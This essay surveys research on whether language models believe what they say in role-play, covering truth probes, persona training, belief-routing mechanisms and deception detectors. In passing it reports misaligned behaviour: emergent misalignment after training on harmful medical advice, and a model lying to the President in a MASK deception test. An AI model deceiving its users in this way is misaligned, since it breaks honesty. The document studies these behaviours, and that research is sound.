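Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black had a model play 15 personas from the past in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims it would have endorsed and 120 false claims on matching topics it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Since both sets of claims are false, any difference in how their readings change should come from the persona rather than from whether the claims are true.

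The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers gave it the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of the context, described the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers told the character's life story in the first person without giving a name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
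- Open Character Training began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it, and then trained it further on the character's descriptions of itself.

They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. After they trained Llama on harmful medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

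The probe read the activation at the last token of each statement, which the researchers placed in the user's turn. They converted its score s into a calibrated score

z = (s − F) / (T − F),

where F is the average score of false statements and T the average score of true ones. An average falsehood therefore scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. The "lift" is how far z rises. Because fine-tuning can change the truth direction itself, the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

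They also tested behaviour. In one test, the model has just asserted a false claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Lift | Claims defended | Answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
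| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts are not strictly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment was measured at layer 56 and is the rise for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. The figure for character training was measured at layer 30 and is the rise for endorsed claims minus the rise for rejected ones. At layer 56 that difference was +0.20, which is more reliable because the original model's probe did no better than chance at layer 30 when the statements were in chat format. Using the layer 56 figure does not change the order of the three methods.

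Persona fine-tuning resembles the planner's supposition. The model answered 98% of questions about details such as its name and birthplace in character, so the small lift doesn't mean that it failed to take on the role. But it seldom stood by the character's false claims. It may have backed down partly because the character would have. The instructions for Darwin, for instance, describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the persona models defended 65% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted.

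High rates of defence are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including claims about ordinary geography, on which their probe readings had hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues call this general rigidity. As with the implanted facts, defending a claim under challenge doesn't show that evidence regulates it.

Within the persona models, a claim's probe score was weakly correlated (0.21) with whether the model defended it. The model had about a 7% chance of defending a claim that scored one standard deviation below average, and about a 27% chance of defending one that scored one standard deviation above.

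### The protection gap

The persona influenced the probe's readings even under methods that had little effect on the calibrated score. Sturgeon and colleagues define the protection gap as ΔB − ΔR, where ΔB is the average change in the probe's score for false claims the persona would have believed, and ΔR is the average change for false claims it would have rejected.

"Protection" is accurate because the readings fell for every kind of statement. With a system prompt, the average score at layer 30 fell by 0.91 for claims the persona would have believed and by 1.88 for claims it would have rejected, a gap of −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. Scores for the persona's false beliefs fell less than those for other falsehoods, but they did not move towards those for truths. At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the 32 questions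 and answers.

The gap of 0.93 is in the probe's raw units, so it can't be compared directly with the lift of 0.05, which is on the calibrated scale from 0 to 1. On the calibrated scale, with a probe fitted to the fine-tuned model, persona fine-tuning produced a gap of −0.03 at layer 56, which is no protection. The general fall in the readings is also weak evidence of what the model accepts. Under the system prompt, readings for simple facts that people in every era would have known fell by 2.38, more than for any other kind of statement, and the model had surely not come to doubt those facts.

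In Llama, the gap doesn't depend entirely on the particular persona either. Questions and answers about the right character produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30, a mixture of facts from the lives of the other 14 characters produced 0.67, and encyclopedia facts produced about 0.35. Most of the effect in this condition could therefore come from a context full of biography or general information. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

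A request to play Darwin is not evidence that the aether exists, so strong regulation would rule out the request changing the reading. Weak regulation would allow it if evidence also changed the reading, which this study did not test.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies agree about settled facts that have nothing to do with the role. Gemma's readings for general science stayed much the same through both conversations. The apparent conflict concerns claims that belong to the role, which reversed in Gemma and hardly moved in Llama under prompting and persona fine-tuning. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this:

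| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe position | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | End of a full statement from the user |
| Claims tested | The model's consciousness, chakras | Beliefs from the past that are now known to be false |
| Context | Several turns in which the model makes such claims | A description of a character, or facts about its life |
| Comparison | Factual answer against false answer | False claim against other false claims |

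Some of the topic questions in the first study are contested. Lampinen and colleagues count it as factual that Gemma has no subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute, and Gemma gave the expected answers only 86.4% of the time with no context. A reading that starts near the boundary can cross it more easily. However, the old beliefs in the second study also started close to the midpoint of the calibrated scale and did not cross it. After persona fine-tuning they averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before.

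The content of the context probably matters more. In the chakras conversation, the chatbot asserts the things the questions are about. A prompt that describes Darwin's era and his work on natural selection doesn't mention the aether, so the model has to infer what he thought about it. Slocum and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that a prompt arguing for a false claim did move ordinary truth readings towards "true", so the difference between Gemma and Llama is unlikely to explain everything.

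The length of the pretence alone explains little of its effect. Playing opposite day reversed the original direction in three short exchanges, whereas a story written in response to a request for ten pages had almost no effect on the refitted direction.

The position of the probe may also matter. A full statement can be true or false whoever says it, whereas the word "Yes" has no subject matter of its own. Its activation can only represent something about its place in the exchange, such as whether it is the right reply for this speaker to give. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they moved the statements from the user's turn to the model's, which suggests that whose turn contains the statement is not decisive. But they still probed complete statements, not one-word answers.

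*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reads a third position, the token just before the model answers "True" or "False", and trains a classifier to predict the answer that the instructions call for. Such a reading should change when the instructions do, so a reversal would not show that the model's beliefs had changed.

A direct test would combine the two designs. Llama could play Darwin in two ten-turn conversations, defending the aether in one and discussing barnacles in the other. In both, the experimenter would measure the truth representation at "Yes" after "Does the aether transmit light?" and at the end of the full statement. If only the measurement at "Yes" reversed, and did so in both conversations, the position of the measurement would explain the disagreement. If both measurements reversed, but only after Darwin had defended the aether, what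 the context asserts would explain it.

### One slot for belief and reality

A model can also represent what a character believes without playing that character. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where in the network a model separates a character's belief from reality. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model will complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

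The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the answer. If copying the model's position along these directions from a text with a green cup into a text with a blue one changes the answer to "green", the directions carry the colour. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief controlled the answers about reality about 90% as strongly. The model therefore uses one "value slot" for both the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its real colour.

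The model separates the believed colour from the real one at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a component from a text about someone's belief about another object, which had a different colour, and copied it into the last token of a question about the cup. The answer became the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour of the other object. A component from a text about reality had the opposite effect. The researchers call this mechanism a router, because it selects which of the two colours the model gives. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief dropped from 96% to zero.

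The slot may hold a belief that the text states or one that the model infers from what the character saw. For example, Anna might see one person paint the cup but miss another repainting it. When the researchers switched which painter she saw, the model changed its answer about what she believed in roughly 99% of cases. When the text stated her belief, adding a clause about what she saw rarely changed the answer. These models therefore represent Anna's inferred belief as depending on her evidence, which matches the regulation account of belief. This doesn't show that the models' own states depend on evidence in the same way.

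In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that the routers for beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations have much in common. Directions fitted to one kind of context also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, the transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models. This fits the point about belief and possible-worlds boxes that two attitudes can share a location as long as something else makes them behave differently.

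The same paper reports a result that bears on functional accounts of belief. A rule in the text assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one set of directions always changed the model's reported colour but never its answer about who should get the object. Another set always changed the answer about who should get the object but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. If a person believes that a cup is blue, the same belief guides what she says and what she infers. In this small model, an experimenter could alter one without the other, although the separation was much less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B.

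In these experiments, "reality" is only what is described as real in the text. There is no actual red cup, and a model that treated the whole text as a supposition would still answer "red" when asked for the fact. The router separates parts of the context from each other without distinguishing what the model believes from what it merely accepts.

Steele and colleagues' results might still help explain why the two studies of role-play disagree. When a question in their texts didn't specify whether it was about belief or reality, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. Models might similarly take a bare statement about the aether to be about reality, while a "Yes" in the middle of a role-play is the character's answer. This is a conjecture, since Steele and colleagues tested neither truth probes nor role-play.

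### Asserting and merely saying

When an actor playing Darwin says that the aether transmits light, he isn't asserting it. Moore's paradox arises only for assertions, so a person can read "The gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and sensibly comment, "but I don't believe that."

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this understanding in 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. For 200 propositions, they described a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

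When Robin read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of it rose by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering and 40 if they did not. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The classroom setting alone can't explain the change, because acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin did not read from the worksheet, rose far less.

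Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reach these judgments. They described 12 situations for Robin and had each model rate what she would say in them. Most models predicted that she would assert what she believes, even against her evidence. For example, they predicted that if Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't, she would say that it isn't safe. The researchers separately asked each model which situation Robin was probably in when she uttered one of Moore's sentences. Many models picked the walkway case, although they had treated the sentence as something she would not say there. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

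The models' written reasoning suggests that they used a simpler method. They often applied a rule about the paradox, and Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This supports the earlier worry about testing the norm account, that a model could draw the right distinctions between belief and supposition because people draw them in its training text. But the study is about Robin's beliefs, and it leaves open whether a model holds any of its own states to the standard of truth.

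### Whose belief a probe measures

If a probe's truth reading changes when a model starts playing a character, we could say either that the model's belief has changed or that the probe has begun to measure the character's belief. The choice between these descriptions depends on what kind of thing has the belief.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies this quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead attributes mental states to characters. It argues that a character emerges within a conversation and isn't intrinsic to any one model, since a user and several models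 can sustain it together. Jonathan Birch objects that a character can't have psychological continuity if several models take turns producing it.

Gemma's readings reversed after a script written by another model, which fits the view that a character belongs to the conversation. The scripted argument about consciousness is harder for Chalmers's proposal to explain, because the readings changed with each speaker even though there was only one conversation and one memory. If the conversation has one believer, that believer keeps changing its mind for no reason. If there are two characters, each has a steady opinion and the probe reads whichever one is speaking.

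There is also reason to expect probes to follow the speaker. Ravfogel and colleagues designed their artificial language to imitate speakers who are consistently more or less truthful. A network trained on such text could predict it better by representing how reliable the current speaker is, and that representation should change when the speaker changes.

Attributing beliefs to characters would make the criterion impossible to fail if an experimenter could credit a reading to the model when it stays fixed during role-play and to the character when it moves. She therefore has to decide in advance whose belief she is testing. The model's belief should survive a change of role when the evidence stays the same. The character's belief should change when the character gets new evidence, but not when the character is only told to pretend. For example, a Darwin character who reads that experiments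 failed to detect the aether should begin to doubt that the aether exists, but he should not begin to doubt it just because the user asks him to play opposite day. None of these studies tested a character's readings in this way.

### Descriptions that models treat as invitations

An experimenter may also start a role-play without meaning to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty in language models. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze. It seems to have taken the prompt as a writing exercise, in which case it was writing a character's lie rather than lying itself.

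Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. Most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the prompts were, so these answers don't establish how it viewed them before it was asked.

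The same uncertainty affects the bridge test. If the model treated the report of a closure as the opening of a story, its truth reading might not rise, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the reading does not respond to evidence.

Smith and colleagues found one way to tell from behaviour whether a model is only playing along. After the MASK prompts, they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity. It almost always dropped the character and described itself as Gemini. But when a system prompt stated that the model was Qwen, which another company makes, Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, although convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

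The plain statement seems to have really changed what Gemini believed about itself. If Gemini had only been obeying its system prompt, the instruction to pretend should have worked just as well. The plain statement was also fairly good evidence, since a system prompt normally comes from whoever set up the model and knows which one it is. Gemini's acceptance survived ordinary attempts to end a role-play and could give way to evidence, as a belief should. Smith and colleagues observed only what Gemini wrote. A truth probe could show whether the reading for "I am Qwen" rises after the plain statement and stays low after the instruction to pretend.
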